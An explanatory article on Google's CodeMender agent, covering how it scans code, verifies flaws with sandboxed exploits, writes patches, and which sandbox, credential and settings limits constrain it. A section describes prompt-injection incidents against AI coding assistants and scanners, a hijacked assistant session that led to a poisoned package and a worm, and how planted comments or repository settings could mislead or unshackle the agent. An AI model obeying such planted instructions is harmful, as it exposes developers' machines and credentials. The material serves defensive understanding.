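# How Google's CodeMender Agent Rewrites and Tests Vulnerable Code in AI Threat Defense

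## What Google launched and what CodeMender does in it

Google AI Threat Defense is a security platform that Google Cloud launched on 27 May 2026. It helps companies find weaknesses in their software and systems, decide which ones matter most, and repair them before attackers exploit them. CodeMender, an AI agent from Google DeepMind, does much of the repair work. It reads a program's source code, looks for security flaws, attacks the program to check whether the flaws are real, and then writes and tests changes that should remove them. A developer decides whether to accept each change. In late November 2026, CodeMender was still in preview, so customers could use it but Google had not yet made it generally available.

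### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. Many vulnerabilities start as ordinary programming mistakes. For example, a program might reserve memory for a picture and then copy the picture in without checking its size. If the picture is too large, the extra data overwrites neighbouring memory and often crashes the program. Programmers call this mistake a buffer overflow. An attacker who chooses the extra data carefully can sometimes make the program run the attacker's own instructions. The doctored picture is an exploit, which is code or input that takes advantage of a vulnerability.

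Something similar happened with libwebp, a widely used library for compressing images (a library is code that many programs share). *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) cites a buffer overflow in libwebp that an attacker used as part of a "zero-click" exploit against iOS, the iPhone's operating system. "Zero-click" means the victim did not have to open or tap anything. The flaw is listed as CVE-2023-4863 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

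A patch is a change to code that aims to remove a vulnerability. In the picture example, it could be a single added line that compares the size of the file with the size of the reserved memory. Writing the patch is only one step in the usual repair process. First, a colleague, an outside researcher or a scanning tool reports the flaw. The security team then triages the report, which means working out whether the flaw is real, how much damage it could do, and who should deal with it. A developer writes the patch and tests whether it fixes the original problem and whether it causes regressions, which are failures in things that worked before the change. Another developer reviews the change. Finally, the company releases a new version and installs it wherever the old one is running.

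Google has identified bottlenecks at two different stages of fixing vulnerabilities. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed*, the CodeMender product page, puts the bottleneck at triage, where teams spend time on false alarms. Clemens Viernickel, a product director at Google Cloud, put more weight on the later steps in a July 2026 call with analysts. He said that discovering a vulnerability now takes minutes to days, while developing, testing and approving the patch can take 20 to 70 days, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*. He has called this difference a "remediation gap", according to The Stack's *Google joins AI vulnerability fight with code fixing agent*. Google is selling a remedy for the delay, so its figures are best read as rough. The two bottlenecks call for different tools, because better verification would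 shorten triage but do little for a patch awaiting testing and approval.

### The launch of 27 May 2026

Google Cloud's chief operating officer made the case for the new platform in the launch post. Attacks that used to take weeks can now take hours or days, wrote deSouza (2026), in *Introducing Google AI Threat Defense to help you outpace the adversary*, and companies that repair flaws by hand cannot keep up. The post divides the work into four stages:

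1. **Prepare.** The company reduces what an attacker can reach from the internet, and settles in advance who is responsible for fixing what.
2. **Scan and prioritise.** Fast, cheap models check everything continuously. Slower and more expensive ones examine the systems where a flaw would do most harm, such as login code or anything that handles sensitive data.
3. **Remediate.** The platform generates fixes, tests them and helps to roll them out.
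4. **Monitor.** Other agents watch the running systems for attacks, because scanning code before release cannot block an attack that is already under way.

AI Threat Defense combines four Google products and businesses. Gemini, Google's family of AI models, analyzes code. Wiz, a cloud security firm that Google bought for $32 billion, maps what a customer has running and exposed, and ranks flaws by the risk they pose there. CodeMender writes and tests the fixes. Mandiant helps customers plan their response and introduce AI-generated patches without overwhelming their engineers. Help Net Security's *Google AI Threat Defense targets attackers using AI to find flaws faster* describes Mandiant as Google's threat intelligence and incident response practice.

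For the remediation stage, Google promised that fixes would appear in the developer's editor or command line while the developer was still working on the code. The platform would generate tests to verify every fix before any patch went live. CodeMender would also rewrite older code in memory-safe languages, which prevent mistakes like the buffer overflow above, and analyse how libraries depend on one another so that linked changes could go out together. Labels on the repaired libraries would let a company trace which model had produced each patch and when.

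The boldest promise was deSouza's stated goal of cutting the time to remediate "from weeks to minutes", and in the next sentence he claimed that the platform achieves this speed. His post gives no measurement to support the claim and doesn't specify which steps the minutes cover. An agent could plausibly write and test a small patch in minutes, but under Google's own process a developer then reads and approves it, and the company still has to release it.

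The launch post also claimed that other model providers "simply hand security teams a massive, unprioritized list of AI-generated alerts", while Google delivers prioritised fixes. Every alert creates work for somebody, and a finished fix can reduce that work, but only if it is correct and takes a developer less effort to check than it would have taken to write.

The Decoder's launch report, *Google Cloud responds to AI-accelerated cyberattacks with a platform*, called it unclear how reliable the generated patches are in production and how companies would handle errors when the system changes live code on its own. The doubt about reliability was fair, but the concern about autonomous changes does not match Google's later description of the product. According to Google Cloud's July product page, CodeMender does not apply patches to a customer's version control system or push code to production,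 and a developer has to approve every change.

### What CodeMender is

The mid-November 2026 version of Google Cloud's *CodeMender overview* describes CodeMender as a harness around a large language model. A harness is the prompts, tools and control logic that turn a general model into an agent for one kind of work. Customers can choose the model, but the harness is Google DeepMind's. The company argues that the model is better at finding and fixing flaws with the harness than alone.

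CodeMender works in three steps, which a user can run separately:

- **Find.** The agent scans source code for flaws. A user can also import a list of suspected flaws from another security tool.
- **Verify.** The agent builds the program and attacks it with a proof-of-concept exploit, one whose only purpose is to show that the vulnerability is real. This happens in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a running program can reach.
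- **Fix.** The agent writes a patch and tests it. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*, add that a language model acting as a judge checks whether the patch disrupts anything the application already did.

The developer receives the patch as a diff, which shows line by line what the patch adds and removes. CodeMender looks for flaws as well as repairing them, so it covers part of the second stage of AI Threat Defense as well as the third.

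Only part of CodeMender's work happens in the developer's own environment, although Google often describes it as happening there. A client program on the customer's machine reads the files, compiles the code, and runs the tests and exploits, while the agent that does the reasoning runs on Google's servers. The client sends the agent the file contents and snippets it needs, along with the results of the commands it runs, but does not upload whole repositories (where teams store their code).

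CodeMender's range of programming languages has widened since the July preview, when Help Net Security's *Google gives developers an AI bug hunter that also writes patches* (2026) listed C/C++, Go, Java, Python, Ruby, Rust and TypeScript. By mid-November the default set in the overview also included C#, Kotlin and PHP. Google does not publish formal evaluations for individual languages, and Google Cloud warns that results will vary outside the default set.

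### From research project to preview

Google DeepMind first presented CodeMender on 6 October 2025, as research. Popa and Flynn reported that the project had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source software in six months, and that human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. They hoped eventually to release CodeMender as a tool for all software developers, but said they were taking a cautious approach.

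Customers could not simply start using CodeMender on the day AI Threat Defense launched. The launch post demonstrates its command-line program and mostly describes it in the present tense, but also says customers "will be testing CodeMender" on the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, Google's platform for running AI agents. CodeMender first appeared in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) on 21 July, eight weeks after the launch.

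The public preview began on that date. How public it was is a little unclear, because the release notes have two entries for that day and one adds "for select customers". Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* reported the next day that companies could use CodeMender either through the Agent Platform or as a component of AI Threat Defense. Robinhood, Salesforce and Palo Alto Networks were among the early customers, according to Constellation Research, and Google's Chrome and YouTube teams were using it internally. Google limited the version of CodeMender with Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model tuned for security work, to a small number of governments and trusted partners.

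Some of the features Google described in July were not yet available. Gerstenhaber and Viernickel marked one of them, which would let Wiz call on CodeMender to scan code, as "coming soon". This matters for the claim about prioritised fixes because Wiz identifies which systems are exposed and could direct CodeMender to the riskiest code first. The feature that lets Wiz have CodeMender fix a known flaw carried no such label. By November Wiz had its own AI code scanner in preview, and Help Net Security's *Google puts new limits on AI agents that hunt threats* describes teams using CodeMender to repair the flaws it finds. That may reduce the need for the missing feature, although the scanning is done by Wiz's tool rather than CodeMender.

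The launch post promised access to leading models from several companies, and in July Google promised that CodeMender would support third-party models "later this year". The Stack noted at the time that the "model-agnostic" tool ran only on Gemini. In mid-November, the documentation still listed only Gemini models, ten in all, and the two that Google added on 19 and 23 November were also Gemini models.

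The product has changed quickly. The release notes run from version 0.4.0 on 18 August to version 0.23.0 on 19 November, sometimes with two releases in a week. The default model changed from Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.7 Flash in late August and to 3.8 Flash in mid-September. A test in July therefore used a rather different tool from the one a customer would have installed in November.

In November Google also announced controls over what the agent may do. Help Net Security lists isolated environments for simulated attacks, human checks before the agent writes files or runs commands, and scans limited to one folder or to recently changed files. Some of these controls came earlier. According to the release notes, mandatory confirmations were part of the July preview, the first sandbox arrived on 4 August, and scanning of changed code followed on 24 September.

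The same November report states that CodeMender remains in preview. The release notes up to 23 November do not announce general availability for CodeMender, and the entry for that day labels support for the newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, as "Preview".

### What it costs

Constellation Research reported that, as of July, Google planned to charge for CodeMender by usage after the preview ended. Google published a price before then. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*, in a version from late November 2026, lists introductory rates for CodeMender on Gemini 3.8 Flash or 3.7 Flash of $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The rates rise to $1.50 and $7.50 on 1 January 2027.

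The documentation's sample usage display shows a session with 40,000 input tokens, 12,000 output tokens and 60,000 in total. The other 8,000 are presumably the model's internal reasoning, which Google bills as output. At the introductory rate, that session would cost about 10 cents. These figures are only an example, and a scan of a large repository would use far more tokens.

Stronger models also cost more. Users can select Gemini 4 Argon in CodeMender, and its list price from 1 December 2026 is $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. From 12 January 2027, Google will also charge for cache writes in CodeMender sessions on two other Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen. Cache writes store text so that the model can reuse it at a lower price.

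## Setting up the agent and limiting what it may do

A CodeMender customer installs a small command-line program, `cm`, on Linux, macOS or Windows and connects it to a Google Cloud project. The November 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Install and configure the CLI* gives the remaining steps. The user needs permission to run agent sessions in that project. After logging in, the user runs `cm init` in the top folder of the code, which creates a settings file, `config.yaml`, that defines what the agent may do on the machine. The `cm health` command tests the login, the settings, the connection to Google and the user's permissions, in that order, and stops at the first failure.

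### How the agent acts on the customer's machine

The `cm` program is the local client for the agent, which runs on Google's servers. Suppose a developer asks CodeMender to check whether a suspected flaw in a login page is real. The agent first has to build the program, but it has no copy of the repository, so it asks the client to run the build command. The client first checks the command against any list of forbidden commands the customer has written and asks the developer to approve it. If the developer agrees, the client runs the command inside the sandbox and sends the output back to Google. The agent reads the output, such as an error message about a missing file, and requests the next step.

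With this design, Google can enforce limits in the client rather than relying on the model to follow instructions. A model can misread an instruction, or an attacker can manipulate it into ignoring one. The client applies the same rule regardless of why the agent makes a request. Google executives Chandu Thota and Brad Calder have argued for this approach with other agents too, ones that handle customers' email, documents and cloud systems. Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026) quotes their statement that policy checks and human confirmation "have to live in the request path".

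### What Google receives and how long it keeps it

The client sends the hosted agent pieces of code, command results, vulnerability information, proposed patches, metadata, diagnostics, error reports and usage figures, according to Google Cloud's overview. It stores scan results, exploits and patches on the customer's machine, according to Google Cloud's product page. The machine is worth protecting because it may hold a list of unrepaired flaws and working exploits for some of them.

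By default, CodeMender's scan command goes through the chosen folder file by file, according to Google Cloud's scanning guide. Google says that source code never leaves the machine "in bulk". This is true of any single request, but over a whole repository, the pieces sent could add up to a large share of the code. A company deciding whether to allow CodeMender should probably assume that Google's servers will process most of the code it scans.

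The client also collects telemetry on its own use by default. This includes the user's account and project, the command and model, the number of lines scanned, and the number of suspected flaws by severity. It also includes whether the sandbox was on and whether the user had turned off confirmation prompts. Google Cloud excludes source code, file paths, prompts and patches, and customers can turn telemetry off with an environment variable (a named value that programs read from the system they run on).

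Google's descriptions of its data retention seem to conflict. In the July announcement, Gerstenhaber and Viernickel promised "zero retention of source code data". But according to the Google Cloud overview, as of mid-November, Google keeps session data, including code snippets, for up to seven days so that users can resume interrupted scans. On the Google Cloud product page, Google says it retains no source code, prompts or patches beyond the data for active sessions, which it encrypts and stores for up to seven days from the start of the session. "Zero retention" therefore seems to mean that Google keeps no long-term copy. A company whose contracts forbid any outside storage of its code should go by the seven-day figure.

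Customers can delete session data earlier by calling the `DeleteInteraction` function. Google promises that it does not train models on customers' code and that its engineers cannot read customer data in the production system. Companies that want tighter control can route traffic over a private network and set a perimeter around their Google Cloud resources to reduce the risk of data leaks, but the agent still needs to see the same data to work.

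### Prompt injection

An agent that analyses a company's code also reads content written by outsiders, because most software includes third-party libraries with their own comments, documentation and error messages. A language model takes in all of this as text and cannot reliably separate the material it should analyse from the instructions it should follow. An attacker can exploit this by planting instructions in the material, a technique called prompt injection. If it works on an agent that can run commands, the attacker may gain some use of the developer's machine.

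Attackers have already done this to coding tools. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026) describes a series of incidents from March 2026 in which a group that Google tracks as UNC6780 stole credentials for AI services and used prompt injection to manipulate AI coding assistants and security scanners built on language models. The scanners resemble CodeMender more closely than the assistants do, because they also read suspicious code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*, the same group's malware has placed malicious files in the hidden project folders that coding assistants use. CodeMender keeps its project settings in a hidden folder of this kind, `.codemender`.

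In another case Mandiant investigated, an attacker hijacked a developer's active session with an AI assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. After the developer's machine installed it, the attacker stole access tokens and spread a worm across about 100 internal repositories. Because the attacker had already broken in, the case provides little evidence about how easily text in a repository could mislead an agent, but it shows how much damage can follow when an assistant runs where valuable credentials are accessible. Mandiant advised checking recommended packages against an approved list, keeping credentials where the tools cannot reach them, and restricting the network connections a workstation can make. CodeMender's default settings now cover the last two.

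### The limits on files, networks and commands

The defaults below come from the November 2026 version of Google Cloud's setup page.

While CodeMender scans, the sandbox makes the customer's code read-only, and commands can write only to a separate folder for that session. The code becomes writable when CodeMender verifies and fixes flaws, because those steps require more access. The sandbox still protects a few places, including the folder of Git hooks, which are scripts that the version control program Git runs automatically, for example when a developer commits a change. If the agent could write a hook, its code might run later, outside the sandbox, under the developer's account. The sandbox protects CodeMender's settings folder for a similar reason.

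The agent can normally access only the project it is working on. A customer can list other folders in the settings file if a build needs them.

The sandbox blocks all outgoing connections from the commands it runs. This stops a misled agent or a malicious build script from sending stolen data to an attacker's server or downloading more code. The client's connection to Google stays open because the agent needs it to work. Customers can remove the block entirely, but Google does not yet let them limit access to a list of approved addresses.

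**Credentials.** The sandbox hides the folders where developers commonly keep login keys, including those for Amazon's and Google's cloud services. It also removes environment variables whose names suggest they hold secrets, such as those ending in `_TOKEN` or `_PASSWORD`. This protects only credentials stored in the usual places or under the usual names, so the agent could still read a password typed directly into the source code.

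CodeMender asks the developer before it runs a command or writes a file. Each prompt has its own setting and is on by default. During scans, however, CodeMender runs commands without asking if the sandbox is on and the network is closed, because the commands then cannot change the code or connect to outside systems. For repairs, an August version of Google Cloud's *Fix code vulnerabilities and manage diffs* describes a prompt before each change to a file. Approving a change only applies it to the developer's working copy, and the developer decides later whether to commit it.

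A user can skip the prompts for one run by adding `-y` to the command. According to the Google Cloud scanning guide, commands still run inside the sandbox unless the user also turns it off. Keeping the two settings separate is sensible because prompts are the weaker protection. A developer who has approved many harmless build commands may not read the next one closely.

Customers can forbid commands by writing a denylist in a file named `command_policy.yaml`. It can block a program by name, such as one that downloads files, or block a pattern, such as any attempt to push code to a shared repository. The file starts as a template with every rule inactive, so it blocks nothing until someone edits it. Even a careful denylist has gaps, because an agent blocked from using the usual program for deleting files could still delete them with a short Python script. The denylist works best as an addition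 to the sandbox, for commands that a company never wants an agent to use.

CodeMender runs without a time limit by default, but a customer can set one for each command. A separate setting, also off by default, ends a session that has stopped making progress. Both are worth using for unattended runs because Google charges for the tokens the agent uses.

Separate flags turn off the sandbox, the restriction to the project folder and the denylist for a single run, so a user can relax one limit and keep the others.

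These controls restrict what the agent can do on the machine, but they cannot ensure that its analysis of the code is correct. A comment planted in the code might lead the model to classify a dangerous function as safe, even if the agent runs only permitted commands.

### Settings that come with a repository

A team can store a CodeMender settings file in its repository so that everyone uses the same build command and scans the same folders. But anyone who can add a file to the repository can add settings, and a developer who downloads a stranger's code also downloads the stranger's settings. Without some restriction, an attacker could write a settings file that turns off the sandbox, then wait for someone to run CodeMender on the project, without needing prompt injection.

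Google Cloud's November setup page describes rules that block this route. A repository's settings can make the user's own safety settings stricter but cannot loosen them. For example, a repository can turn on the sandbox or the confirmation prompts, and it can shorten a time limit but not extend it. The client ignores repository settings that would turn off the sandbox or the prompts, open the sandbox's network, give the agent access to other folders, or redirect the client to a different server.

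The build command needs its own rule because a repository can have a legitimate reason to supply one, but an attacker could put almost anything in it. If the sandbox is off, the client asks the user before running a build command from the repository, even with `-y`. If nobody is available to answer, the client refuses to run it.

This protection has two limits. The first is that a repository's settings can add to the list of folders and file types that CodeMender's scan skips, and can lower the maximum file size. Teams need this to avoid wasting time and tokens on generated files, but an attacker could use it to keep malicious code out of the scan. For code from an unknown source, it is safer to run `cm` with the `--no-project-config` flag, which ignores the repository's settings. The command `cm init --verify` shows the settings that a repository has changed and any that the client has blocked.

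The other limit, which matters more to managers, is that the flags a developer types take priority over the repository's settings. A team that turns on confirmation prompts for everyone therefore cannot stop a colleague from adding `-y`. The rules protect a developer from a repository, but to enforce a policy on its developers, a company would have to control the machines where CodeMender runs.

### How the defaults changed between August and November

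The August 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Install and configure the CLI* described the sandbox as off by default. Unless the user turned it on, the agent ran commands directly on the developer's machine, with confirmation prompts as the main safeguard. By November the sandbox was on by default.

Several other protections appear only in the later version. The August page did not mention a read-only workspace for scans, a denylist, or automatic hiding of credentials. It suggested that users could protect their login keys by listing them in the settings, but this stopped the agent only from changing the keys, not from reading them. It also gave no rules for combining a repository's settings with the user's, even though the client looked for its settings file in the project folder. This suggests that a repository could have supplied its own, looser settings. A single flag, `--unrestricted`,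 removed both the sandbox and the folder restriction.

The August documentation was also confusing about prompts. It listed the setting for confirming file writes as `false` but then gave the default as `true`. Anyone who installed CodeMender that summer and copied settings from the page should check them again.

Gerstenhaber and Viernickel were more reassuring in the July announcement, where they wrote that CodeMender runs its exploits in an "isolated, customer-managed sandbox". The release notes recorded the first built-in sandbox two weeks later. The term "customer-managed" may explain the discrepancy, since customers could supply their own virtual machine, but the product did not yet isolate anything for those who hadn't.

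On the November page, Google also states that customers run CodeMender outside a sandbox environment at their own risk, and cites a section of its service terms. The August page had no such warning. Google doesn't specify on the November page whether a virtual machine counts as a sandbox environment when the built-in sandbox is off, so a company that plans to use one that way should check the terms.

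### Choosing between a sandbox, a container and a virtual machine

Developers can isolate CodeMender with its built-in sandbox, a container or a virtual machine. A container packages a program with everything it needs and keeps it apart from other programs on the same computer. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer, including the operating system. The main technical difference between the three is whether they have their own kernel, the core of an operating system, which controls access to files, memory and devices. The sandbox relies on the kernel of the developer's machine, and containers usually share the kernel of the computer they run on, so a flaw in that kernel could let a malicious program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and an attacker who defeats it must still break out of the virtual machine to reach the computer it runs on.

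Google Cloud's setup guide compares the three. Google recommends the built-in sandbox for everyday work on a developer's own machine but doesn't recommend a particular use for the other two, so the last column below goes further than Google does.

| Method | Advantages | Drawbacks | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | Starts at once and can use the tools already on the machine | Weaker isolation than a virtual machine; experimental on Windows | A laptop, for the company's own code |
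| Container | Good isolation and the same environment every time | Needs container software; cannot directly use tools on the local machine | A shared build server |
| Virtual machine | The strongest isolation | Slow to start and heavy on resources; cannot directly use tools on the local machine | Untrusted code |

On a laptop, the built-in sandbox is enough for most work on code the company wrote itself. On Windows, the sandbox may need administrator rights and does not work with every system configuration, so a container or virtual machine may be less trouble.

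A shared build server runs jobs for many teams, often as part of a CI/CD pipeline, the automated steps that build, test and release software after each change. Running each job in a new container prevents its files from affecting the next job, and Google Cloud supports packaging `cm` in a container for this purpose. Nobody is at the terminal to answer confirmation prompts, so CodeMender does not run the commands that need confirmation. This is safe but leaves the job unfinished. Teams will therefore turn the prompts off and rely more on the container to limit what the agent can do. The container should hold no passwords or keys that the job does not need.

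A virtual machine that the team deletes afterwards is the best option for code from an unknown source, because CodeMender will build and run that code and write an exploit meant to trigger unintended behavior. Leaving the built-in sandbox on inside the virtual machine adds a second layer of isolation and blocks network access. Help Net Security's November report on the new controls presents the sandbox and an isolated virtual machine as the two places where businesses can simulate attacks.

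### How a wrong setting shows itself

The most likely early problem is a build that fails because the sandbox blocks its downloads. Many projects fetch their dependencies during the build, with commands such as `npm install` or `pip install`. Without a working build, CodeMender cannot properly test an exploit or a patch. The error may look like a fault in the project, particularly if the same build works when the developer runs it by hand.

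Google Cloud offers three solutions: the developer can download the libraries before starting CodeMender, open the sandbox's network, or turn the sandbox off for that run. Downloading the libraries beforehand takes a little more preparation but keeps all of the sandbox's protections. Opening the network allows connections to any address. Turning off the sandbox is the quickest option but the worst, because it also exposes the developer's credentials and removes the protection for Git hooks.

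Other limits can also break a build. A project that needs an access token to fetch a company's private libraries may report a failed login because the sandbox has removed the token. A tool that always writes to the system's usual temporary folder, `/tmp`, will also fail, but tools that follow the standard setting for temporary files will use a safe folder instead. In an automated job, the message "warning not acknowledged" means that CodeMender was waiting for a person to accept its general warning about running commands and changing files. The `-y` flag does not skip that warning, which has its own flag.

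These failures are easy to notice, but a mistake in the scan settings can produce a report that lists no flaws. CodeMender skips every file whose extension is not on its list, and in November the default list left out shell scripts and common configuration formats such as YAML and JSON. A scan with those defaults would miss even a serious flaw in a shell deployment script. CodeMender also skips folders that usually contain outside libraries, including `node_modules` and `vendor`. A team should check which files CodeMender read before relying on a report that lists no flaws.

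## Finding flaws and confirming that they can be exploited

CodeMender's fix command starts from a finding, a suspected vulnerability that CodeMender has recorded under an identifier in a database on the customer's machine. A finding normally gives the file and lines where the flaw seems to be, describes the problem and rates its severity. These details give CodeMender something to test, because an exploit that works on the flawed code should fail after the patch.

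CodeMender cannot repair a flaw that it fails to record at this stage, and a false finding may lead a developer to review a change to code that was already safe.

### Scanning the code or importing a list

CodeMender can get findings from three kinds of scan or import them from another tool. The table lists the commands as of late November 2026.

| Method | Command | What it covers | Time and tokens |
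|---|---|---|---|
| Deep scan (the default) | `cm find` | The chosen folder, file by file, with several files in progress at once | Likely the most of the four |
| Quick scan | `cm find --quick` | The chosen folder, in a single agent session | Less than a deep scan |
| Scan of changes | `cm find --diff` | Changed code and closely connected files | Depends mostly on the size of the change |
| Import | `cm report import` | Whatever the other tool reported | No scan needed |

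In August, Google Cloud's *Scan and verify code vulnerabilities* recommended scanning 10 to 50 files at a time, which would be tedious in a repository of several thousand. Google added the deep scan on 24 September and made it the default on 21 October. According to Google Cloud's release notes, the deep scan first uses fixed rules to discard irrelevant files, then analyses batches of code in parallel, and finally checks the suspected flaws again. Google said it changed the default because the deep scan has higher recall, meaning that it finds a larger share of the real flaws. The release notes give no figures for the improvement.

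A quick scan has to cover the whole folder in one session, so it suits a small folder or a first look.

Developers can use the scan of changes to check new code before merging it. The scan examines the changed code and its "1-hop neighbor files", presumably those that directly use the changed code or that the changed code uses. It leaves out flaws that existed before the change, which keeps the report short. But a change can also cause problems beyond those files. For example, if a developer loosens a function that cleans up user input, the damage may appear in a page that relies on the function through two other files. Early versions also had trouble with deletions, but Google announced on 12 October that the scan now catches removed security controls, such as a deleted permission check.

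Importing suits companies that already have a scanner and a long list of unconfirmed alerts. Google Cloud's *Import third-party security findings* lists JSON, CSV and SARIF (a standard format for code analysis results) as the accepted formats. Each entry needs a file path and some description of the flaw. If an entry has no severity, CodeMender rates it as medium, so a team should check that its export includes the original ratings. An entry with neither line numbers nor a code snippet applies to the whole file, so the agent has to search for the flaw when it writes a fix.

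According to a July report by Help Net Security, CodeMender's own scans look for memory corruption, injection flaws, web security issues, cryptographic weaknesses and insecure data handling. An injection flaw lets an attacker slip commands into text that the program should treat as plain data.

Each finding gets one of four severity levels, from low to critical. According to an August version of Google Cloud's *Manage sessions and export reports*, a critical flaw is one that could do severe damage and that an outsider can reach directly. The rating also requires either a working exploit or a high-confidence analysis of how untrusted data flows through the program, so a flaw can be rated critical even if no one has exploited it.

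### How much a scan costs

Google's guides do not give typical times or token counts for the different scans. The closest figures are in a sample display in Google Cloud's overview, where a session takes 3 minutes and 42 seconds and costs about 10 cents at the introductory rate. If each file in a 1,000-file repository needed a similar session, a deep scan would cost about $105, or $210 at the standard rate from January 2027. With Gemini 4 Argon at its December price, it would cost about $560. The sessions would take about 62 hours one after another, but a deep scan runs several at once to save time. These estimates are rough because the example is made up, and the true cost could be several times higher or lower.

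OpenAI gives a similar range for its comparable tool, Codex Security. It says a first scan can take several hours for some repositories and multiple days for larger ones. Later scans are usually faster because they focus on new changes.

Users can budget for a scan by running it on one typical folder, checking the token count with `cm stats`, and scaling that up to the whole codebase. They can also cap the running time with `--duration`. When CodeMender reaches the cap, it reports what it has found so far, so the report may cover only part of the code.

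### What a scan leaves out

Even in a deep scan, CodeMender skips certain dependency folders and configuration files, along with several folders of build output. Google says it leaves out large dependency and build folders because scanning them takes a lot of time and tokens. As a result, if a company keeps a copy of a vulnerable library such as libwebp in its `vendor` folder, a default scan will not examine it.

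The default list of file types now includes Terraform files, which describe cloud infrastructure, and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs, according to Google Cloud's November setup page. It still leaves out common configuration formats. In August, Google Cloud "highly recommended" adding such files because modern applications often have vulnerabilities in their deployment settings. In November, it only mentioned that users can add them, but the reason still applies.

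CodeMender also skips hidden files and folders unless the user adds `--include-hidden`. These include the `.github` folder, where many teams keep the scripts that build and release their software. An attacker who can alter those scripts may be able to tamper with every release. Google raised CodeMender's size limit from 500 KB to 2 MiB per file on 5 October.

Bugs in CodeMender have also left gaps in its scans. Until 10 November, CodeMender could report zero findings for a folder it had no permission to read. Until 16 November, it could skip an ordinary source file because a comment resembled a marker for test or generated code. A team that got a clean report from an earlier version should probably scan again.

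### How CodeMender tests a finding

A scan can also report flaws that do not exist. On 12 October, for instance, Google fixed a bug that had produced findings for nonexistent files. The verification step is meant to catch false positives before anyone spends time on them. The user runs `cm verify` with the finding's identifier, and CodeMender then works through roughly these steps:

1. **Plan.** The agent locates the suspect code, even if it has moved since the scan, and traces how data from outside could reach it. The user can add background, such as which part of the login process to concentrate on.
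2. **Build.** The client compiles the program on the customer's machine, normally inside the sandbox.
3. **Write the exploit.** The agent writes a small script that should trigger the flaw. It goes in a folder named `.exploit`, which CodeMender tells Git to ignore so that nobody commits the script by accident.
4. **Run it.** The client runs the script in the sandbox and returns the output to the agent. The agent can run further commands if it needs to, but since 5 November CodeMender has limited these exploratory steps so that a session can't go on forever.
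5. **Run it again.** After the agent finishes, CodeMender reruns the exploit script before it marks the finding as verified.

The rerun is a useful safeguard because it does not rely on the agent's account of what happened. Users can skip it for high-confidence findings with the `--skip-exploit-verification` flag, but the flag's effect has changed. In August, it made CodeMender analyse the code without running any exploit. According to Google Cloud's late November guide, the agent now writes and runs an exploit even with the flag, and skips only the rerun. A team that added the flag to an automated job last summer to avoid running exploits should remove the flag or change the job.

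The build is a likely point of failure. In addition to the network restrictions, the agent's commands have a time limit of two minutes by default and five at most, according to the October release notes. A large C++ program can take longer to compile. The `cm build` command runs the project's build command inside the sandbox, so developers can find build problems before paying for a verification session.

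### What each result proves

If the exploit works, the flaw is real and reachable in that build of the program, with those settings, on that machine. This is much stronger evidence than a scan, which relies on the model's reading of the code. A working exploit still doesn't show that an attacker could reach the flaw in the live system, where a firewall or login page may block access. The exploit script might also call a function directly with data that the rest of the program would never pass to it.

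Developers should therefore read the script, which they can locate with `cm report --artifacts`, and check that it attacks the running program. A bug fix from September shows that some verification scripts use `grep`, a tool that searches text for a pattern. Searching the program's output for signs of a successful attack is reasonable, but searching the source code would only confirm that the suspicious lines are there.

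A failed exploit proves much less than a successful one. The program may be safe, or the agent may have lacked the skill to write a working exploit. Some flaws appear only when two events happen at nearly the same moment, and others need a database or an outside service that the sandbox cannot reach. If the program never compiled, the test provides no evidence about the flaw. Since 11 November, CodeMender has kept the exploit's output when the script hits an error, which helps a developer tell a broken build from an attack that the program blocked.

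CodeMender tracks findings in four states, which Google Cloud defined in August:

- **Open:** CodeMender has detected or imported the flaw but has not yet verified, fixed or dismissed it.
- **Fixed:** CodeMender has applied a patch, and its tests indicate that the exploit no longer works.
- **Dismissed:** The finding is a false positive, someone has already fixed the flaw, or CodeMender is not confident enough that an attacker could exploit it.
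- **Reopened:** A later scan has detected a fixed or dismissed flaw again.

There is no separate state for a verified finding, although the report shows the verification result alongside the state.

The dismissed state is the riskiest because it includes both incorrect findings and findings that CodeMender could not confirm. Dismissing a finding also mutes future alerts about it and removes it from the list of open findings. Before 28 October, a bug left findings open even when the agent had judged them unexploitable. Fixing the bug made the records more accurate, but a real flaw can now drop off the list because the agent failed to exploit it. A security team should review dismissed findings rated high or critical, and can rerun `cm verify` on any of them.

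If a session runs out of time before confirming that the flaw is exploitable, the finding stays open and the command ends with status code 50. This is the cautious choice, since an unfinished test gives no reason to dismiss the finding. An automated job that receives code 50 should try again or send the finding to a person to check.

### Does verification eliminate false positives?

Google has described the benefit of verification inconsistently. For the preview of 21 July, the release notes in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026) used the word "reduce" for the effect on false positives. In its August guide, Google promised to confirm exploitability "while eliminating false positives", but by late November the same sentence again used "reduce". Since Google had used the weaker word before August, the November change was probably not a retreat. Google's marketing still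 goes further than its documentation, as Google Cloud promises on the CodeMender product page to "definitively prove exploitability".

A successful exploit rules out many false positives but not all, because the script itself can be faulty or unrealistic. A company could cut false positives further by requiring a working exploit before it fixes anything, but it would then leave unfixed every real flaw that the agent failed to exploit. OpenAI, whose tool also tries to reproduce each flaw in an isolated environment, likewise claims only that this helps to reduce false positives.

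### Choosing a model

Verification results depend heavily on the model, because a weaker model will exploit fewer of the real flaws. As of 23 November 2026, CodeMender uses Gemini 3.8 Flash by default. Users can set a different model for each of scanning, verifying and fixing with the `--model` flag. The newer general models include Gemini 4 Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon.

A job that names a particular model needs updating before Google retires that model, because requests to a retired model fail. Google scheduled Gemini 3.6 Flash for retirement on 19 November 2026 and Gemini 3.7 Flash for 28 January 2027.

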